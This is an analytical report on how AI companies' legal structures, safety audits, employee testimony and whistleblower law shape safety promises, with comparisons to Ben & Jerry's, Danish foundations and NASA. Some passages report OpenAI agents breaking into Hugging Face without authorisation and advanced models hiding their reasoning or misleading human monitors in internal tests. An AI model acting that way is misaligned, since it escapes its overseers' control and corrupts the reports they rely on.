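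SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, confirmed on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. By the summer, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's index and from a D to an F. For the first time since the index began, it did not return the institute's survey. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

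The merger probably did not cause the decline. One of the reviewers' most serious complaints was that people had used Grok on a large scale to generate sexual images of real people, including children. That scandal peaked in January 2026, before SpaceX confirmed the purchase, and xAI had weakened its safety policy months earlier. Musk was in charge before and after both legal changes, so his priorities explain xAI's record more easily than its legal form does.

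### Three audits

Three systematic audits allow a wider comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divides the eight promises that companies made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered each question for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. These differences are too small to mean much, since the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Companies with no products that made images or sound also got full marks for labelling such content, which presumably helped Anthropic.

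Legal form predicted the scores poorly. Inflection AI, another public benefit corporation, scored 36.7%, about half Microsoft's score, although Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff by then. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, predicted the scores better. Its six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Those six are mostly very large or well-funded companies, which have the resources to document what they do.

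In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance counts for a quarter of the total score, and culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, or 2.5% of the total. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. The researchers assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.

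The Future of Life Institute assesses companies more broadly. For its 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including safety tests, news reports and answers to its own survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how to weigh the evidence. The institute also campaigns on AI, which affects what the index measures. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute had organised.

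| Company | Legal structure | White House promises (2024) | Policy: governance | Policy: culture | Safety index, overall (2026) | Safety index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 80.0% | 49% | 63% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | Under a charity throughout; a PBC since 2025 | 83.3% | 35% | 20% | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 76.7% (Google) | 12% | 12% | C (2.01) | C- |
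| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 66.7% | 15% | 3% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | Benefit corporation until 2024; part of SpaceX since 2026 | Not included | 16% | 58% | F (0.65) | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with special structures, take the top two places overall in all three audits. If structure had nothing to do with the index grades, they would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two of its nine places. But two of the audits give credit for structure itself. The Future of Life Institute treats a company's legal form as one of its governance indicators, and SaferAI's researchers gave points to Anthropic for having a trust and to OpenAI for its safety committee.

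This overlap does not explain the whole result. Averaging the index's five grades other than governance gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0, so the order stays the same. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is modest, and OpenAI's nearly disappears.

Scores also vary widely among companies with the same legal form. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese developers simply as for-profit companies, and their scores range from 0.33 to 2.01, a spread more than twice the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Something other than legal form must explain the difference between Google and Mistral, perhaps money, the age of the research group or the beliefs of its leaders, and it could also explain the difference between Anthropic and Google.

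A company can also write a strong policy without a special structure. G42, an Emirati technology company, scored zero on SaferAI's questions about oversight by a board committee or an outside body. With those questions left out and the rest rescaled, G42 and Anthropic both score about 48% on governance. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, though, so G42 may have known better than most companies what the assessors wanted.

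### What the scores leave out

These audits mostly score what companies publish, which can be misleading, as the culture scores show. SaferAI's researchers gave xAI 58% for culture and OpenAI 20%, partly because xAI's policy promises to protect whistleblowers. They gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up and Google DeepMind 0%. The Future of Life Institute reached almost the opposite conclusion from different documents, which included survey answers as well as published material. It rated the quality of whistleblowing policies out of ten and gave xAI 1.0 and Google 5.6. Neither score measures whether an engineer at either company would feel safe reporting a problem.

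SaferAI warns that it may overrate companies that write detailed promises and then ignore them, and gives Grok 4's missing model card as an example. The Future of Life Institute says that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. Auditors who rely on documents can read a company's public charter but can't observe its habits, so they will tend to find more evidence of structure than of culture, even at a company that keeps its commitments mainly because of its culture.

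Changes in wording over time are more informative than a single score. Google DeepMind's earlier safety policy named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. The September 2025 version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also let the company justify releasing a model on the ground that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that internal practice may not have changed. But readers can no longer ask whether a particular council met, because the new policy doesn't name the body responsible.

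None of the audits measures whether a company keeps its promises when doing so becomes difficult. That would require a dated list of each company's promises, a judgment about when each one became difficult to keep, and a record of what the company then did. The White House study comes closest, but it gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

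Better audits would not solve the problem that founders chose their own structures. Ideally, researchers would assign trusts to some companies at random. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six systems of AI oversight and has a similar problem. It cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker rules, because companies designed their own voluntary rules for the most capable AI.

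DeepMind comes closest to being a company that wanted a special structure and was denied one. Its 2026 grade on the index was below Anthropic's but close to OpenAI's. If its founders were about as worried about AI as the other companies' founders, this suggests that structure makes at most a modest difference to what the index measures. But Google's size, wealth and older businesses also affect the grade, and one company is very little evidence.

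### Do all structures lead to the same place?

In her report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Lévesque asks whether the leading companies' structures affect what they do. She observes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all start from the view that AI matters too much to be left to ordinary corporate incentives. But she concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", because they depend on investors for the capital that AI needs. Even Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion.

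Companies with and without special structures have retreated from military bans and from promises to pause, which supports her conclusion. Her explanation fits Google less well. Google can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising profits, and its two founders hold a majority of shareholder votes, so outside investors could not have forced it to drop the weapons pledge. If dependence on investors were the main cause, Google should have found its promises easier to keep than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Competition with other AI companies, which Google gave as a reason, explains its decision better.

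Lévesque's claim that companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of money is also too strong. Anthropic gave up federal business to keep its limits on military use, and Google withdrew from a $10 billion competition in 2018. These decisions are exceptions to the general pattern, but an account of why promises last has to explain them too. As far as outsiders know, the pressure in both cases came from staff or leaders rather than from anyone with a legal right to intervene.

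### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen also think that the special structures have failed, but they conclude that state company law should change. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still suffer from the usual problems of company boards, such as conflicts of interest, which are worse in AI because the same investors back several competitors. They see the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024 as a sign that nonprofit control was ineffective. Instead of letting each founder invent a structure, they would have the law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

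The committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, order regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the rules. It is modelled on the audit committee that American rules already call for at listed companies, which oversees their accounts and handles complaints about them. Fan and Nguyen accept that the requirement would cost start-ups money, but consider the danger serious enough to justify it.

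The proposal would fix some of the weaknesses in the cases above. xAI could not have operated with Musk as its only director or ended the requirement by quietly amending its charter. Expert directors would also be harder to mislead than the part-time generalists who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023.

But the committee would have less power than the one OpenAI already has, because Fan and Nguyen do not give it the right to stop a release. Its members might also owe their seats to the founder they are supposed to check, since a founder who controls the shareholder vote can choose the directors. An audit committee can rely on accounting standards and professional auditors, but AI safety has no equally settled standards. A committee may also achieve little alone. SaferAI's researchers gave Naver, a South Korean internet company, 90% for board oversight of risk but only 10% for its safety policy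 as a whole.

A change in state law would also be easy to avoid, because American companies can choose where to incorporate. Musk chose Nevada for xAI, although most start-ups with venture capital incorporate in Delaware. A federal requirement, or one that applied wherever a company sold its models, would be much harder to avoid. It would also produce better evidence about whether structures work, because companies whose founders never wanted a safety committee would have to have one.

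## What insiders say and what they would do

Employees see things that published policies don't show, such as whether managers listened to a colleague who raised a concern. Their testimony is the most direct evidence outsiders have about an AI company's culture. But the company chose whom to hire, and outsiders hear only from those who are willing and legally free to speak. Many of them also own shares in the company.

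### One employee's conditions for quitting

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who joined in 2021, has written down what would make him resign. He wrote some of the conditions before he joined and others when subjects such as the RSP and the LTBT came up. He shared some of them in a LessWrong discussion. He would quit if he came to think Anthropic was on balance bad for the world, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also quit if Anthropic abolished the LTBT without a good replacement, severely or wilfully violated the RSP, or misled the public about it. He decided in advance that he would not treat his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

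He trusts the current leaders but thinks it "extremely important" that a binding mechanism stop directors from gradually coming to favour shareholders as the stakes rise and new people take over. The trust is meant to be that mechanism. On this view, the structure is a safeguard in case the company loses its present culture. His conditions also help protect the trust, which is safer if abolishing it would make staff leave. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders alone cannot overrule the trustees, employees who value the trust could also protect it by voting.

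Another participant accepted that the trust had formal control but doubted it had much real authority. This critic suspected that Anthropic's leaders had about as much influence over the choice of directors as the trustees did, and thought governing Anthropic should be the trustees' full-time job. The critic still called Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build AGI, while adding that this was not a very high bar, and credited Dario Amodei and other executives rather than the trust. That judgment rests partly on private knowledge, so readers cannot check it.

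The critic also worried that leaders could weaken the trust without changing its rules. After the OpenAI crisis, Time magazine paraphrased Anthropic's general counsel as assuring investors that the same thing could not happen there. Trustees will find it harder to act if everyone expects them to be passive. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the article was materially wrong on several points. He has served on nonprofit boards and related committees for about a decade, and he complained that most online critics don't understand how such bodies normally work. The critic answered that a board working normally would still be far too weak to govern a technology this dangerous.

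Some of the critic's remedies would give the trustees their own source of information. For example, a safety researcher could report to them regularly, ideally as an employee of the trust who holds no shares in Anthropic. The critic also suggested that Amodei tell his staff that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board or the trust if they tried to remove him, and that employees should not help undermine them. The critic thought this would constrain him, because much of his power comes from his employees' loyalty.

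In the earlier worked example, such a statement would raise the chance that the company obeys its guardian, the step where OpenAI's board failed. Amodei could still break his word, and he would be tempted to if he believed that the trustees were about to wreck the company. But employees who remembered the statement might hesitate before signing a letter like the one OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. The critic doubted that Amodei had already made such a statement, though outsiders would not necessarily know if he had.

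When the third version of the RSP dropped the promise to pause, another participant asked Hatfield-Dodds why this was not a wilful violation, and what would count as one. He answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". As examples of violations, he gave knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report and retaliating against someone who reported a breach. He also thought the new version was better because following the old one would not have led to good outcomes.

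This position is consistent, but it means his condition about the RSP protects only what the policy currently requires. He says a bad enough amendment could still cross his other lines, about the leaders' integrity and the company's effect on the world, but those depend on his own judgment at the time. His condition about the trust is easier to check, because outsiders would see whether the trust had been abolished and whether he had left.

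### Letters and a court brief

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*), and six stayed anonymous (The Hill). They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar criticism about risks, create an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. These measures would not make a model safer by themselves, but they would make it harder for a company to hide a bad safety culture.

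In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees defended the company's existing governance structure in a brief that Lawrence Lessig filed for them in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Latsonas, they suggested that the planned change raised questions beyond structure, about how far OpenAI could drift from its mission. Former employees could say this more easily than current ones, who depended on the company for their pay and might have gained from a structure that was more attractive to investors.

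In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged their own companies to refuse the same demands. In TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accuse the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They said this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". This is the problem of the hundred engineers described earlier, and a public letter is a sensible way to address it, though OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

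A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

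Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also lists Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

The number of signatures is impressive, but the signatories asked much less of the companies than those of the 2024 letter did, and they did not call on any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were agreeing with their employers, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they would oppose those employers. The letter is better evidence about competition, because people at rival companies agreed that the world might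 need to slow down and that it lacked the means to do so together. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a sharper disagreement between staff and leaders. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that executives no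 longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delay in training a recent model and said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

The report is good evidence that some people at both companies are seriously worried, but it doesn't show how many. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. If OpenAI did that, its Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release would be of little use, as it was in the Hugging Face attack.

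Some employees have expressed similar fears under their own names. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over the safety of AI. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested. Two colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve superintelligence alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

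Marks's remark seems to contradict the claim that executives are out of touch. But he may have been thinking mainly of senior researchers, and executives can worry about AI in general while underestimating the danger of a particular model. Hubinger and Marks could publicly agree with someone who had just resigned in protest, which counts in favour of Anthropic's culture. However, Anthropic's leaders often warn about AI themselves, so the two were not departing far from the company's position. Public criticism of a specific decision by Amodei would be a harder test of that culture.

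### Why the testimony may mislead

Shares give current employees a reason to speak well of the company, or at least to say nothing that would lower its value. Coxon's decision to give up his shares makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right. Employees with large stakes can also be sincere. Hatfield-Dodds tries to correct for this bias with his rule about ignoring his pay, but nobody else can check how well it works.

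Who a company hires affects what its insiders say about safety. Anthropic has attracted people who already worried about AI, so their concern does not show that the company's culture made them worried, or that the culture would survive if the company began hiring different people.

Departures can change how a company's safety culture looks even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think its safety work is inadequate. If 30% of them leave in a year, compared with 10% of everyone else, 140 critics remain in a staff of 860, and their share falls from 20% to about 16%. A reporter who interviewed only current employees would find slightly less discontent than before, while one who interviewed only the people who left would find that 60 of 140, or 43%, were critics. These numbers are invented, but critics will make up a larger share of leavers than of remaining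 staff whenever they are more likely than their colleagues to leave.

People who leave do not always fully explain why. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, the safety researcher Mrinank praised his colleagues' "willingness to make difficult decisions" and said he was entering a period of silence. Confidentiality rules also limit what current staff can say. When someone on LessWrong raised an internal message from Amodei, Hatfield-Dodds confirmed he had seen it but declined to comment, citing Anthropic's confidentiality policy, which he supports.

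Anonymity lets people speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether a critic runs safety tests or has only heard about them. Nearly half of the signatories of the 2024 letter were anonymous, compared with just under a quarter for the July 2026 letter. The later letter was presumably safer to sign, since the heads of some companies supported it.

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the agreements became public that May, OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, and said that it had never done so. But when US senators asked whether it would also give up the power to exclude critics from private share sales, it only repeated its assurance about cancellation. Without such a sale, shares in a private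 company are hard to turn into money. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

### What whistleblower law now protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can do many dangerous things without breaking the law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids these developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

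The law also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel, and to brief their officers and directors on the reports at least every quarter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises the chance that the board knows what the managers know. But a quarterly briefing might still come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after an internal team first noticed their unauthorised activity.

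SB 53 meets only some of the demands in the 2024 letter. Its special protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. They also don't cover disclosures to the press, so an employee who has tried every official route and then goes public takes a legal risk. Since August 2026, whistleblower rules in the European Union have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

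### Have staff saved a promise?

None of these letters clearly made a company keep a safety promise it wanted to drop. The 2025 court brief comes closest. About a month after the former employees filed it, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. But the state attorneys general, who could try to block the original plan, probably mattered more. At most, the former employees helped a governance structure survive by supporting people who could enforce it. The 2018 protest at Google led the company to make a promise, but staff could not stop Google from dropping it in 2025.

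Successful resistance may also leave no public trace. Managers may abandon a plan because they expect their best researchers to resign. Staff can keep a promise by doing the work, as when several teams at Anthropic made Claude harder to jailbreak. Staff probably look less effective than they are, because letters and resignations tend to become public when quieter methods have failed.

An anonymous survey of the whole staff would be better evidence than any of these letters, because its results would not depend on who chose to speak. The Future of Life Institute's survey questions companies, not a sample of their employees. A useful survey would ask about attitudes and also about events, such as whether respondents had raised a safety concern in the past year and what happened next. Somebody other than management would need to run it, repeat it with the same questions, and include people who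 had recently left. If a company published the results before its next difficult decision, outsiders could compare what its staff believed with what the company then did.

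## Evidence from other industries

OpenAI's nonprofit has overseen a profit-making business only since 2019, and Anthropic's trust dates from 2023. Other industries have longer records and many more cases, but most of those cases involve promises that weren't about a dangerous technology.

### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect the social mission. Fried and Reiter describe this history and its disputes in detail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

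The board had eleven seats. Nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could be removed only if a majority of them asked for it. Unilever filled the other two, one of them with the chief executive. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand, and it oversaw the company's charitable giving. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all staff ultimately reported.

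For two decades the board and Unilever settled their differences in private. The board says it objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever gave way. But tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell its ice cream in Israel expire at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel by other means, against the board's wishes. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under Hebrew and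 Arabic names in Israel and the territories it controls.

The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024, accusing it of breaking the settlement and censoring Ben & Jerry's political statements. Unilever denied censorship. In December 2025 it finished separating its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit disqualified Mittal and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members were gone, leaving only two directors, both linked to the owners.

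In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the second suit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he ruled that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

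### Did the guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They blame the structure, as they do at OpenAI, and add that a goal as open-ended as benefiting society gives no clear basis for rewarding people who pursue it well. They know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, where self-appointed guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. Investors had no way to remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, unlike at Anthropic, and both of those companies suffered a public breakdown.

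Two breakdowns in two cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if half of all such arrangements eventually broke down, a sample of two would both be failures a quarter of the time. The second case is also disputable, since OpenAI's board may not have set back its own mission.

The harm to investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that month. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things could have affected the price. The New York state pension fund's stake was worth $111 million, less than 0.1% of Unilever's value of about $150 billion. The lawsuits and bad publicity were costly, but nobody has separated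 their effect on the share price from the effect of the poor results.

The claim about the mission is stronger, since Zinger went from a licence with an end date to permanent rights. However, he was already selling the ice cream in the West Bank before the board acted, and the settlement did not give him the English trademarks. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott was never part of the company's historical mission, whose eleven priorities included sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. If they are right, the directors failed at a goal they had added themselves. That failure is weak evidence of how well the board protected the original priorities, and its first twenty years may have been a success. To find out, we would need to know which of those priorities Unilever would have dropped without the board.

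The case is better evidence about the difference between formal and real authority. The directors had final authority over the brand, but Unilever controlled the money and its chief executive controlled the staff and the website. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are stronger in this respect because they choose a majority of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The 2026 ruling shows a different weakness, which is that guardians may hold rights they cannot enforce in court. California's attorney general can go to court over OpenAI's agreement with the state, but no public official had a similar role at Ben & Jerry's.

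Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is less likely to break down because a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust. They accept that this power also makes it harder for trustees to protect the public. They wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic's listing gave its founders and employees much more say over ending the trust. They add that guardians like these trustees may achieve little if only one or two companies have them, because competitors without guardians will take the opportunities those companies give up.

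Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure is untested, and that people should judge such arrangements over decades, with less agreeable successors in mind. Ben & Jerry's board operated for 21 years before its first open breakdown. By that standard, it is too early to call Anthropic's trust a success or a failure.

### Companies owned by foundations

Many companies controlled by foundations have not had this kind of trouble. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and a charitable trust that supports a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey. Fried and Reiter think these examples should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because both controlling bodies need their company's profits to pay for their charitable work and so want much the same thing as other shareholders.

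The largest body of evidence comes from Denmark, where such foundations are common. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, against 10% of the rest. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and replaced their managers less often, after adjustment for size, industry and performance. They averaged 0.48 on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, while the others averaged 0.46, a statistically significant but small difference.

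The gap in survival partly reflects when founders set up foundations. A typical founder might do so about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached the age of 30. By 60, 80% of the ordinary ones had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The gap is still large, but founders probably choose a foundation when their company already suits a cautious, long-term owner. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family-owned ones to close or be taken over in a given year. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped to fund the research.

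The study supports one part of the structural explanation, that a legal form can keep an owner in place and make the company more patient. Thomsen and colleagues, drawing on Kreps, argue that employees have more reason to trust an informal promise when the owner will still be there to face the consequences of breaking it. In the earlier model of promises without a court, such an owner would have a higher d. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the research, also provides some evidence about conduct, reporting that foundation-owned companies tend to pay their employees well and dismiss them less often. But it warns that these companies need good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

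Danish foundation-owned companies differ from AI companies in how they are funded and what their owners are trying to achieve. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own earnings, whereas AI companies have relied on enormous sums from outside investors. A Danish foundation's most important goal is usually to preserve its company, so it rarely has to choose between the company and its mission. Keeping the hardest promises in AI, such as a promise to pause, could require those overseeing an AI company to risk its survival. In the Danish data, a long-lived company would also count as a success even if it had abandoned every promise it made to the public.

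### What companies advertise and what employees see

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, compared the values companies advertise with what their employees believe about them. They first read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Their more detailed 2013 working paper reports that 70% of the companies advertised integrity or something close to it. Those companies were no more profitable than the rest, no more highly valued by the stock market and no less likely to face class-action suits, but their customers were more satisfied. Claiming a value on a website takes almost no effort, so the claim alone is weak evidence that a company holds that value.

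The economists then used surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies. The employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" on a scale from 1 to 5. A company one standard deviation higher on this rating was about 0.19 standard deviations higher on Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The link is modest, and profitable companies may have happier employees who rate everything favourably. To allow for this, Guiso and colleagues adjusted for answers to less relevant statements, such as "This is a physically safe place to work". The link with market value remained, but the link with profitability was significant under only one of their two adjustments. They don't claim to have shown that integrity causes success.

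Guiso and colleagues' comparison of listed and private companies is more relevant to AI. Employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity about 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. The researchers favour the explanation that keeping one's word has an immediate cost, while share prices are slow to reflect the benefit. But companies that choose to list may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers had surveys from before and after listing for only two companies. The rating fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

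Anthropic has just listed its shares and OpenAI is preparing to, so the finding is a reason to worry about both. But the difference is small, and listed companies that had once received venture capital, as many young technology companies do, showed no such drop. The companies in the survey had also applied to be on a list of the best employers, so the survey probably missed the worst workplaces.

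Guiso and colleagues found that the usual measures of corporate governance, such as the share of directors who are company insiders, had little to do with perceived integrity. Those measures mostly concern how well a company protects its shareholders. They don't cover trusts or charities that protect a mission from shareholders, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the result is very weak evidence against the structural explanation for those two companies. Perceived integrity was also lower where large shareholders held more of the stock, which suggests that ownership matters.

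The study measures financial success, which a company could achieve while neglecting the public. Still, the statement about actions and words is close to a question about whether managers keep their promises, so it would suit an independent survey of an AI company's staff.

### Shared safety norms and injuries

Workplace researchers have studied the link between attitudes and accidents more directly. They usually measure "safety climate", which is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies and practices. It is narrower than safety culture, but a survey can measure it.

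*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many earlier studies of how safety climate relates to accidents and injuries. It reported correlations, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect link, with fewer accidents where the climate is better. The correlation was about −0.39 when researchers averaged the perceptions of a whole work group, but only about −0.14 when they used each employee's own perception. Averaging removes some random error from the answers, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest fits the idea that norms work when people share them, since one worried engineer in an indifferent team may not prevent many accidents.

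Accidents also change attitudes. Staff who have just seen a colleague hurt may rate their employer's safety practices lower, which would produce a correlation even if those practices had no effect. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two directions by checking which measurement came first. An organisation's safety climate correlated at about −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries at about −0.29 with later safety climate. Safety climate therefore does predict injuries, but only weakly, accounting for about 6% of the variation between organisations.

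This is the best statistical evidence for the cultural explanation, because it covers many workplaces and measures harm. It also shows that culture and structure are closely connected. Safety climate is partly a perception of whether managers enforce the rules. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) stresses the importance of strengthening that perception. A company with no rules to enforce would therefore struggle to build a good safety climate.

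These findings may not carry over to AI researchers, whose mistakes rarely injure them. The surveys would also need new questions. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019) reports little agreement on how best to measure safety climate, including whether each industry needs its own questions. Nobody has shown that a safety climate survey predicts AI accidents.

### NASA after Challenger

NASA changed its safety structure after one disaster and then suffered another with similar causes. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against it because of the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. Seals had been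 damaged on earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to accept the damage as normal, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster told NASA to set up a safety office whose head would report directly to the agency's administrator. NASA did so, and resumed flights in 1988. On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth and another seven people died. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch.

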